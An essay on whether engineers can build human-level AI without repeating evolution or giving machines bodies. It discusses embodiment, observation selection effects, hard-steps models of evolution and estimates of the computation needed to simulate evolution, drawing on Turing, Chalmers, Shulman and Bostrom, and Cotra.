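# Can engineers match human intelligence without repeating evolution or building a body?

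## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Human intelligence evolved by natural selection over billions of years. Researchers in artificial intelligence hope to build machines with comparable abilities within decades. Some of them are encouraged by evolution, reasoning that if an undirected process produced intelligence, people who know what they are looking for should produce it sooner. Others answer that evolution produced intelligence only in animals with limbs and senses, living in a physical world and, in the human case, among other people. They think a program that copies only the brain's role may never match human intelligence.

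The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could play the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. He guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be discarded. Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

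An experimenter is unlikely to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so he would have to build one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages." An experimenter can apply intelligence and doesn't have to wait for random mutations. If he finds the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that would fix it.

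Turing was less sure about bodies. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he considered a machine with sense organs that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the sure way to make a thinking machine, but far too slow, and he preferred to begin with games, languages and mathematics, which require little or no body. The report was not published in his lifetime, but according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, the 1950 paper is best read as a successor to it and to a 1947 talk. Turing also remarked in the report that an isolated man does not develop any intellectual power. The philosopher Susan Sterrett explains that he meant isolated from other people, so he was already thinking about the importance of society as well.

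In 1950 Turing still thought that legs and eyes hardly mattered. His example was Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, whose education succeeded because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. But Keller had touch and a working body, so she is a weaker precedent for a bodiless machine than he suggested. At the end of the paper, he proposed either starting a machine on something abstract, such as chess, or giving it the best sense organs available and teaching it English as one teaches a child. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

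### Natural selection and training as searches

Natural selection starts from variation. Offspring differ slightly from their parents, partly through random changes in their genes, and they pass many of those differences on. Differences that help organisms leave more descendants become more common, and small gains accumulate over many generations. This process can be described as a search through possible organisms, though nobody conducts it and it has no target. Intelligence spreads only where, on balance, it helps animals leave more descendants. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* that improvements in intelligence often require extra energy or a slower childhood, and that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefit. Turing observed that evolution also has no way to keep track of the genetic combinations already tried, so it cannot avoid trying them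 again.

Most current AI systems come from a different kind of search, in which engineers train a neural network. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that act roughly like the connections between nerve cells. Engineers run a batch of examples through the network and measure how far its outputs are from the ones they wanted. Their software then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase or decrease would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. The process repeats with further batches. Natural selection involves no such calculation. Mutations are random with respect to what the organism needs, and they are tested only by how well the whole organism survives and reproduces.

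Pretraining is the first and largest stage in training a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. The network receives a stretch of text and has to predict what comes next. The right answer is the actual continuation, so no person has to grade the predictions, and the network can train on a very large body of text and other data. To predict well, it has to learn grammar, many facts, and at least some of the reasoning that people have written down. Developers then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions or to get better at solving problems. People disagree about whether pretraining stands in for evolution, for a childhood, or for neither.

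### Human level, embodiment, coupling and grounding

Shulman and Bostrom call a system "human-level" if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They doubt that any machine will be uniformly human-level, since software is already far better than people in many fields. A machine that reached human level in its weakest subjects would probably be far better than us in others.

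The definition of "cognitive" should not settle in advance whether intelligence needs a body. If folding laundry counts as a cognitive task, a program without hands fails however intelligent it is, while counting only written exams makes the body irrelevant by definition. A fair test might require the program to plan how to fold a shirt, foresee that a sleeve will catch, and learn to control a pair of hands once it is given them. The definition does not cover whether the system feels anything, which is a separate question about consciousness.

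Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. A warehouse robot is embodied, and so is a simulated creature that pushes simulated blocks. Philosophers usually mean something more specific by "embodied cognition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied cognition* (2011) reserves the phrase for cases where the body beyond the brain plays "a significant causal or physically constitutive role" in cognitive processing.

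That definition leaves out a milder view with the same name. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, distinguish weak from strong embodiment. Under weak embodiment, a high-level ability such as understanding language consists partly of activity in brain areas typically used for sensing and moving. For example, when people hear the verb "kick", the brain area for the foot becomes active. Under strong embodiment, something outside the nervous system, such as posture, movement or the workings of the gut, is itself part of the thinking. Weak embodiment should be much less of a problem for engineers, because everything it describes happens inside the skull, and software could in principle have a counterpart to it.

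Coupling is continuous two-way influence between systems. A person walking round a table is coupled to the scene because each step changes what the eyes receive, which guides the next step. Newen and Gallagher describe how people learn the regular relation between their movements and the changes that follow. Enactivists, who hold that perceiving is a form of skilled action, think this relation is at the core of perceptual experience. Pretraining on a fixed collection of text doesn't couple a network to the world the text describes, because the network changes neither the text nor that world as it trains.

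Grounding is the connection between a symbol, or an internal state, and the thing in the world that it is about. Turing suggested that a machine might get it from teachers who pointed things out and named them. He also joked that a machine without legs could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, a term that many readers today know only from books yet use correctly. Those readers have at least seen coal and buckets. A system that had met every word only through other words would lack any such experience, and how its symbols could mean anything is a separate problem.

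### Three claims of different strength

Someone who says that intelligence needs a body may mean only that human intelligence developed in creatures with bodies, or may be making the much stronger claim that no possible mind could be intelligent without one.

The origin claim, that bodies and surroundings formed human intelligence, is the modest one, and in this general form it is hard to dispute. Eyes are an example. Human eyes face forward and their fields overlap across roughly 135 degrees, which gives people good depth perception over a large part of what they see. A horse's eyes sit at the sides of its head. Each covers 200 degrees or a little more, and the two fields overlap across only 65 to 80 degrees. Newen and Gallagher, who report these figures, connect this arrangement with the horse's life as a prey animal, which benefits from scanning almost everything around it. An animal's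 way of life thus helped to shape its skull, which determines what information its brain has to work with.

The practical claim is a forecast that engineers will need bodies, or close substitutes, to reach human-level intelligence. A roboticist might grant that a program could in principle learn from text how objects slide, tip and break, but insist that no amount of text that engineers could practically gather would be enough, so robots or good simulations must supply the experience. Whether the roboticist is right depends on cost and time. A human-level system built without a body or close substitute would refute the claim, and a long run of expensive failures to build one would support it.

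The necessity claim is that nothing without a living body in a world could have human-level intelligence, however much its makers spent. A philosopher might reason that only an organism has to keep itself alive, that only such a being has anything at stake, and that understanding requires a stake. A single bodiless machine that performed all the tasks would be a counterexample. The philosopher could reply that the machine performed them without really understanding, but would then be giving up the claim about performance and arguing about what the word "understanding" should mean.

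Writers do not always fit these categories neatly. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) think that invention, a capacity for complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, together with language, are essential to achievements such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. They attribute the current limitations of chatbots to a lack of embodiment and an apparent lack of awareness. "Essential" suggests that these ingredients are necessary, but "current" suggests a gap that engineers might fill. The practical reading seems safer for embodiment, since a robot could have a body without being alive.

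Evidence for the origin claim does not establish the necessity claim, though people sometimes offer it as if it did. Even if human thought grew out of bodily activity, and experiments find the body still involved in it, it does not follow that thought requires a body. Similarly, the eyes of horses and humans show that eye placement matters to vision, but not that only one placement can give a sense of depth. Horses have some depth perception even where they see with only one eye. According to the older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it "requires further philosophical argument" to get from examples of embodied thinking to a substantial conclusion, such as that functionalism is false. Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how its states work together, whatever material they are in.

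Newen and Gallagher use a car to distinguish causal relevance from constitution. Fuel is causally relevant to driving, but a car with an empty tank is still a car. A motor is constitutive, because without one there is no car. We could add the factory, which made the car but which the car no longer needs. The origin claim is about what produced intelligence, as the factory produced the car. The necessity claim requires showing that the body is like the motor, and also that every possible vehicle needs that kind of motor.

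Philosophers have argued for a quarter of a century about what is part of thinking and what only causes it. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected in 2001 that defenders of the extended mind, who count tools such as a notebook as parts of thinking, mistake causes of thinking for parts of it. Some defenders reject the sharp distinction and hold that the continuous interaction of brain, body and surroundings constitutes cognition. Newen and Gallagher think the debate cannot end until the parties agree on the central concepts. The choice of definition matters for machines. On the strict definition, a constitutive feature is one that the phenomenon could not exist without in any possible world. Redefining constitution as continuous mutual influence makes it much easier to show that the body is part of human thinking, but it no longer follows from this alone that a different system could not achieve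 the same thing in another way.

### Where the two arguments meet

In its short form, the evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers probably can too. Shulman and Bostrom take this version from the philosopher David Chalmers. They also quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the situation with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people achieved it.

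Anyone who argues this way has to say what evolution produced, and the usual answer is a brain. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame are unusually open about this assumption, which they use to argue that a computer emulating a brain would be intelligent. The lecturer asks whether your brain would keep the kind of intelligence it has now if it were in a system very different from your body. Many people will say yes, but the brain in the example has already spent years in a body, among objects and other people. The answer can be yes even if the origin claim is true, and it tells us little about a brain that had never had a body.

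If human intelligence instead belongs to brain, body and surroundings together, evolution's success proves only that the whole combination is possible, not that the brain's share, or a software version of it, could do as well alone. Moravec's comparison is consistent with this. Birds need air as well as wings to fly, but the first aeroplane builders had the same air. A program in a data centre doesn't automatically have objects to handle or people to grow up among, so its makers must provide these or find that it can do without them.

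The embodiment claim, if right, does not defeat the evolutionary argument, but it changes what the argument is about and may considerably increase the computation required. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution, but their figure covers only nervous systems, not bodies or surroundings. They anticipate the objection that evolution had a physically realistic world "for free", whereas a programmer would have to simulate one. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the microphysics, it would take a hopeless amount of computation. They reply that the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that most closely mimics nature. A designed environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, with less effort wasted on evolving fast reflexes or sharp eyesight.

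This is plausible, but they support it with general considerations rather than a trial. They mention that AI programs often develop in very abstract settings, such as theorem-proving and simple game tournaments. That shows that useful skills can arise there, but not that general intelligence can. They also mention that giving the evolving creatures robotic bodies in the real world could avoid the computation needed to simulate physics. However, the real world can't be sped up, so an engineer who had to raise every candidate machine in it would lose much of the advantage that Turing expected experimenters to have over natural selection, unless a great many robots could learn at once and pool the results.

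## Whether the evolution of humans shows that intelligence is easy to produce

Anyone who plans to repeat evolution, in robots or in a simulation, assumes that it would produce human-level intelligence again. Earth is the only planet where we know it has done so. People who cite evolution as evidence that human-level AI is achievable therefore have to show that this one success was not a fluke, which is harder than it looks.

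### The argument as Moravec and Chalmers made it

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) noted that vertebrates and molluscs both descend from a very simple creature with a primitive net of nerves, and that both groups include species he considered intelligent. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probes the bowl, retreats to its lair several times, and then comes out and pulls the cork. He also described elephants that stuffed their bells with mud before raiding a plantation for bananas at night. Some kinds of learning in birds depend on forebrain regions that mammals don't have, which Moravec took as a sign that similar mental abilities had evolved independently.

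Moravec also argued that engineers could follow evolution. The number of attempts needed to find the best arrangement of parts by trial grows exponentially with the number of parts, so it is much quicker to build in stages, making small assemblies first and then combining them. Evolution and engineers both face this limit and both work in stages, so Moravec concluded that nothing that evolved can be impossibly difficult to design. He expected computers to have the power needed for human equivalence perhaps by the 1980s.

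That was far too early, but the delay does not refute him, because "not impossibly difficult" sets no date. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply to another of his papers, doubts that the ideas then current in AI would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power. This seems to me the right complaint, because we can know from an octopus that a design for intelligence exists without knowing what that design is.

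Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then we can produce it before long. He reasoned that evolution did so without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to do it much faster. He defined "before long" as within centuries, provided that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban prevents it. His argument required only a machine as intelligent as an average human, which is a lower standard than matching humans in virtually all cognitive tasks.

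Chalmers listed several ways to resist the argument: evolution might have had supernatural help, or needed an enormously complex history that we could never duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To deal with these, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Someone who thinks that evolution was extraordinarily lucky must then reject the premise about what evolution did, which Chalmers thought remained plausible. But that premise now includes a claim about odds, that humans evolved without extraordinary luck, and the historical fact that they evolved may not support it.

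### Two routes from evolution to engineering

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that people tend to run together. Their argument from problem difficulty has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

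Their argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises but replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon let engineers run artificial evolution with as much total selection as our ancestors underwent in nature. If so, engineers could get comparable results without understanding intelligence.

In the argument from problem difficulty, Shulman and Bostrom accept that humans evolved and are willing to grant that engineers soon do whatever is not extremely difficult. The argument also assumes that a problem that is not extremely difficult for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, and this step needs more support. It depends on optimism about human ingenuity, which has to be justified from outside biology. Too much optimism makes the argument pointless, because engineers who could solve almost anything would not need evolution's example. In *What can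 evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, Shulman mentions fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for us. These examples show that engineers sometimes do far better than evolution, but not that they can do at least as well at everything, and Shulman allows that the advantage may vary from problem to problem.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends much less on ingenuity and much more on computing power. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the computation required is so large that the argument fails unless engineers can search far more efficiently than natural selection did.

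Both arguments also require that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. If it evolved on Earth by luck and failed to evolve on an enormous number of other planets, Earth's history gives engineers little reason for optimism. In that case, they might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets before one simulation succeeded.

### Why our own existence is poor evidence

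Shulman and Bostrom imagine two ways the world could be. Under Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to brains like ours. Most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops human-level intelligence.

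Any civilisation that studies its origins will find that evolution produced intelligent life on its planet, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Its members therefore can't use that finding to infer which is true. This is an observation selection effect, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers. The argument assumes a universe with enough planets, since in a small one Hard Intelligence would most likely leave no observers anywhere.

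Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, the ability of bats and dolphins to find their way by echoes. Sonar evolved on Earth, so it is probably not very hard to evolve. If it were, we would probably be living on a planet without it. We can't infer the same about intelligence, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it had evolved, however hard that was.

The same asymmetry weakens Moravec's comparison with flight. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imagined sceptic doubts an optimist's forecast of flying machines because evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds. The forecast turned out to be right. But birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, and people could have existed without any of them. Their evolution is therefore much better evidence that flight is easy to produce than ours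 is that intelligence is easy to produce, since human intelligence is a single case and we had to evolve it to be considering the question.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, and numbers the rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone is told these rules, but nobody can see into the other rooms. You then learn that your room number is 10 or lower. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

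Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, meaning the group you count yourself as one of. Let the group be everyone in the rooms. Before you see your number, heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000, or 1/100. The probability of heads is therefore

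(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101,

or about 99%. The choice of group matters. If you count yourself only among people who have already found that they are in the first ten rooms, everyone in the group sees the same thing either way, and the probability stays at 1/2.

The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number you should think tails a hundred times as likely. Finding yourself in the first ten rooms then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the probability of heads is 1/2.

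These rules lead to very different conclusions about the evolution of intelligence. If we use the Self-Sampling Assumption and compare ourselves with all evolved intelligent beings, our existence favours neither hypothesis, because every such being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that is common or rare. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, because that hypothesis predicts about that many times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts this assumption should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

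The Self-Indication Assumption does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence arose very quickly and reliably, most civilisations would appear early in the lives of their planets, and others might have colonised Earth before humans could evolve. Intelligence could therefore be several orders of magnitude rarer than one case per solar system. But the assumption rules out a frequency anywhere near as low as one planet in 10^1000, so anyone who accepts it can be confident that intelligence did not evolve through extraordinary luck.

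I wouldn't base a forecast about engineering on this rule, because it would have given much the same answer almost regardless of what biologists had discovered about brains. It also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who follows it and gives a non-zero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom allow that the rule's defenders may accept such results, and then consider what biology can show under the Self-Sampling Assumption. They look for developments that our existence did not require, and they examine the dates of those that it did.

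### What clever animals can show

Octopuses, the most distant of our clever relatives, last shared an ancestor with us at least 560 million years ago. That ancestor was a tiny wormlike creature from which earthworms also descend. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and pass the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises itself.

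There is good evidence that evolution can get from primitive nervous systems to complex learning and tool use more than once, in separate lines of descent. Biologists call this convergent evolution. The evidence largely escapes the selection effect, because the other animals with these abilities are not our ancestors and we could have existed without their becoming clever. It makes complex learning and tool use less likely to be the great obstacle to human-level intelligence.

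But all these animals inherited features from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so perhaps the first nerve cells arose through extraordinary luck. Less visible features of the common ancestor could matter too. Eyes of very different designs have evolved in many lines, but all of them use proteins called opsins, and they share some regulatory genes that the common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure inherited mechanism may have made large brains possible in both octopuses and humans. If so, counting the two lines as independent cases exaggerates how easily intelligence evolves.

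Whether luck in human evolution matters for AI depends on the kind of luck. A favourable climate or a well-placed planet would have helped every animal on Earth, but engineers need neither. Luck in the design of the neuron would be more worrying. Computer models have predicted the behaviour of single neurons quite well, which makes an undiscovered mechanism less likely, but Shulman and Bostrom accept that the models may still miss something important.

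The animals' abilities may also be of a kind that could not develop into human intelligence. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their methods are hard to adapt to other tasks, and an octopus brain might likewise work well but be unable to evolve into a more intelligent one. Crows and elephants seem more general than a chess program, so I think this doubt should weaken the evidence but not eliminate it.

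No other species has robustly human-level abilities, so a larger gap remains between these animals and us. That is weak evidence that the last stretch of evolution to human intelligence was hard. Humans have caused many extinctions and already fill the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first such species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will find themselves alone even where the last stretch is easy. Shulman therefore leaves several possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may follow fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor, there may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans, or our common ancestor may have had a rare kind of brain that could be extended.

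### How many lucky steps there could have been

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter compared the time intelligence would typically take to evolve on a planet like ours with how long the planet's star lets it support life. He saw no connection between biological evolution and the burning of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two times were close. If intelligence typically took much less time than the star allows, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. He concluded that it typically takes much longer, and that we come from one of the rare planets where it evolved in time. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain and then criticise this reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

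Carter attributed the delay to a few hard steps, each of which would take, on average, much longer than the habitable period. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and the final breakthrough in brain development.

The economist Robin Hanson used lock-picking to illustrate how long hard steps should appear to have taken in hindsight. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about successful attempts. In one such attempt, the sorted times were roughly 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but nobody could tell the one-hour lock from the hundred-hour lock. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average in successful attempts, because slower attempts would have run out of time.

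The formula for hard steps comes from the same idea. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and that each has a small, constant chance of happening per year once the previous steps are complete. Consider only the rare planets where all n happen within the habitable period T. Because each step's expected wait is much longer than T, any set of dates in the right order is about as likely as any other. The dates are therefore distributed roughly like n points picked independently at random from the period and then sorted. Each point falls before time t with probability t/T, so all n steps are complete by time t with probability of about (t/T)^n, even if some steps are much harder than others.

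If Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, as Hanson assumed, its habitable period will last roughly 5.5 billion years in total, and humans appeared after 4.4 billion, or 80% of it. Among planets with the same habitable period where intelligence evolved through seven hard steps, about 21% (0.8^7) would have had it as early as Earth did.

The answer depends heavily on how long Earth will stay habitable. Carter expected life to last as long as the Sun's main phase, about ten billion years, so by his estimate only half the time had passed. According to Mills and colleagues, in later models the biosphere, or at least its land plants, lasts another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, which means 70% to 80% of the habitable period has passed.

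| Number of hard steps | Chance of arriving this early, 50% of the period gone | 70% gone | 80% gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 49% | 64% |
| 3 | 13% | 34% | 51% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 8% | 21% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

The upper limit on the number of hard steps is partly a matter of judgment. Mills and colleagues report that Carter settled on one or two, while Shulman and Bostrom give his upper limit as three. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were fewer than eight, but 21% is not a small probability, and someone who wanted to be 95% sure would have to allow about thirteen. With a hundred steps, though, the chance would be about two in ten billion. The record therefore counts strongly against a history in which luck sped up evolution at every stage. If the model is right, nearly all of the evolution of intelligence came from ordinary natural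 selection, with a few long waits in between.

Timing also limits where the hard steps could be. Suppose that our own arrival was the last of seven. The other six would then fall at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees' is about 0.8%. For the 55 to 85 million years since the first primates, the chance is 7% to 11%. Shulman infers that engineers who built a machine with the abilities of a chimpanzee might get little further warning before one with ours. But over the 560 million years since we shared an ancestor with octopuses, the chance is 56%, so timing alone can't exclude another hard step in that period, for which the clever animals are better evidence.

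None of this limits how hard a single step can be. A step that succeeds on one planet in 10^1000 fits Earth's dates as well as one that succeeds on one planet in ten. A single hard step in the evolution of brains could therefore defeat the evolutionary argument. The argument could still hold if a few hard steps were in the origin of life or of complex cells, because engineers already have computers and need neither.

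Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of luck that would not show up in the dates. Suppose that nervous systems arise quickly on most planets, but that only a few early designs can grow into human-level brains, and that whichever design comes first fills every available niche. Most planets would then never produce human-level brains, and on the lucky ones the timing of evolution would look ordinary. For AI, this may be the most important gap in the evidence from dates, because the luck would lie in the brain's architecture. In that case, engineers would have the advantage over evolution of being able to abandon a bad architecture and start again.

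They also consider mass extinctions, which could undo a hard step and make the model undercount. They think this problem is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe. Overall, they judge the evidence under the Self-Sampling Assumption to be mixed, with perhaps moderate support for the claim that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve. I would rate the support slightly lower, because the evidence is good for intelligence up to a crow's level but weak for the rest of the way to human intelligence.

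### Whether there were any hard steps at all

Carter could think of no particular reason why a young planet would delay the evolution of intelligence. Mills and colleagues, some of whom study how life and the Earth's surface changed together, think the early Earth did so because it was unfit for humans and perhaps also for complex cells and animals. Living things changed those conditions, for instance when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, and this made new forms of life possible. If they are right, humans arrived late because the planet took a long time to become suitable, and our lateness is not a sign that our evolution was improbable.

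Shulman and Bostrom had allowed for such delays, but only in addition to the hard steps. Time spent waiting for oxygen leaves less time for unlikely events, which tightens the limit on their number. Mills and colleagues propose that the delays could explain the timing without any hard steps.

For this argument to hold, they have to explain why certain events seem to have happened only once. Their candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Biologists often assume that a unique event was improbable, but similar events may have occurred in lineages that died out without leaving evidence. For example, the ancestors of algae and plants gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this was unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done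 something similar only 90 to 140 million years ago. Scientists know of just three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, and if these had died out long ago, we would probably never have learned of a second case.

An early success may also prevent later ones, so an event that happened only once could still have been probable. The first organisms with a new ability can take the resources that a second group would need, or destroy the conditions in which they themselves arose. For instance, oxygen from photosynthesis ended the chemical conditions in which life began.

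Mills and colleagues concede that their five candidates are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, with the longest gap only two or three times the shortest, and that this makes hard steps more plausible. I think they concede too much, because hard steps are evenly spaced only on average. Points placed at random along a line often leave a longest gap ten or more times the shortest, so even if the steps were hard, we shouldn't expect such regular spacing in any single history.

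Mills and colleagues' case is weakest for the step that matters most to AI, the evolution of human-like intelligence. They argue that tool use, problem solving and communication all exist in other animals, that differences between species are mostly matters of degree, and that several hominins may have had human-like intelligence before our species displaced them. These points are reasonable, but finding the beginnings of an ability in other species does not show that the rest evolved easily. Neanderthals were also so closely related to us that their intelligence is little evidence about the odds from a more distant starting point. Mills and colleagues claim only to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it. If they are right, we lose Carter's reason for thinking that we were extraordinarily lucky, but we still don't know whether the odds were good.

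Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, discuss this alternative but argue that the genetic code and symbolic language were both hard thresholds to cross. These two are close to Carter's original pair. In their view, a code is hard to start because it is useless without something to interpret it, while the interpreter depends on what the code specifies. Genes, for example, encode the molecular machinery that reads genes. The code, its interpreter and the feedback that keeps them working together must all develop together, and small disturbances can easily upset the process. They support this argument with a mathematical analysis of signalling games, but only conjecture that such thresholds explain why technological societies are rare.

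If they are right about language, human-level intelligence was hard for evolution to produce, and both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments share a false premise. The task need not be as hard for engineers, who don't have to wait for language to arise from nothing, because human languages and people who can interpret them already exist.

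## How much computation it would take to repeat evolution

Even if a second run of evolution would also lead to human-level intelligence, engineers could repeat it on computers only if they had enough computing power. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications, and a computer's speed in FLOP per second. The numbers are so large and uncertain that researchers usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

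### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom leave most of the history of life out of their estimate. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells, which may have been much of evolution's work. Their estimate starts with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Testing candidate brains usually takes more computation than any other part of artificial evolution, because each brain has to develop, learn and act before anyone can judge it. For this reason, Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals.

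About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a honeybee just under a million, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles and mammals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

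The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. The required speed is therefore 10^25 neurons, times the operations per second needed to simulate one neuron in real time, times 10^9.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP per second for each neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP per second) | Total FLOP |
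|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic, with each neuron divided into many parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating evolution would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be about 10^34. A figure of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, a thousand times less than their least demanding neuron model uses.

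The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even a century of progress in hardware would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, a supercomputer would take almost exactly 100 years to reach the printed lower figure, about 120 to reach 10^34 and nearly 190 to reach 10^44. They expect a more efficient search to reduce the computation needed, but they can't say whether it would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

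### Counting worms

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a simpler estimate. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from human-level intelligence, but Cotra used the human brain as her guide to what such a system would need. She compared the computation needed to train one with several biological quantities, which she called anchors.

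Her evolution anchor is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. She put the length of that period at about 10^16 seconds. She took the average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. One well-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra allowed each worm 10^4 FLOP per second, or roughly one operation per connection. Together, the animals would perform 10^25 FLOP per second, and over the whole period

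10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra's dates are slightly inconsistent, since she also gives 600 million years and a billion years, which are about 2 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^16 seconds. The differences hardly matter here, because she treated 10^41 as the middle of a distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, skewed towards smaller amounts. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives this anchor as 10^45, but Cotra's report has 10^41.

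Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second matches Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate, although they counted mainly insects and she counted worms. The agreement is only limited confirmation, because both results depend on a neuron taking very little computation to simulate. If engineers had to reproduce neurons in electrical detail, the total would be many orders of magnitude higher.

### Counting a single lifetime

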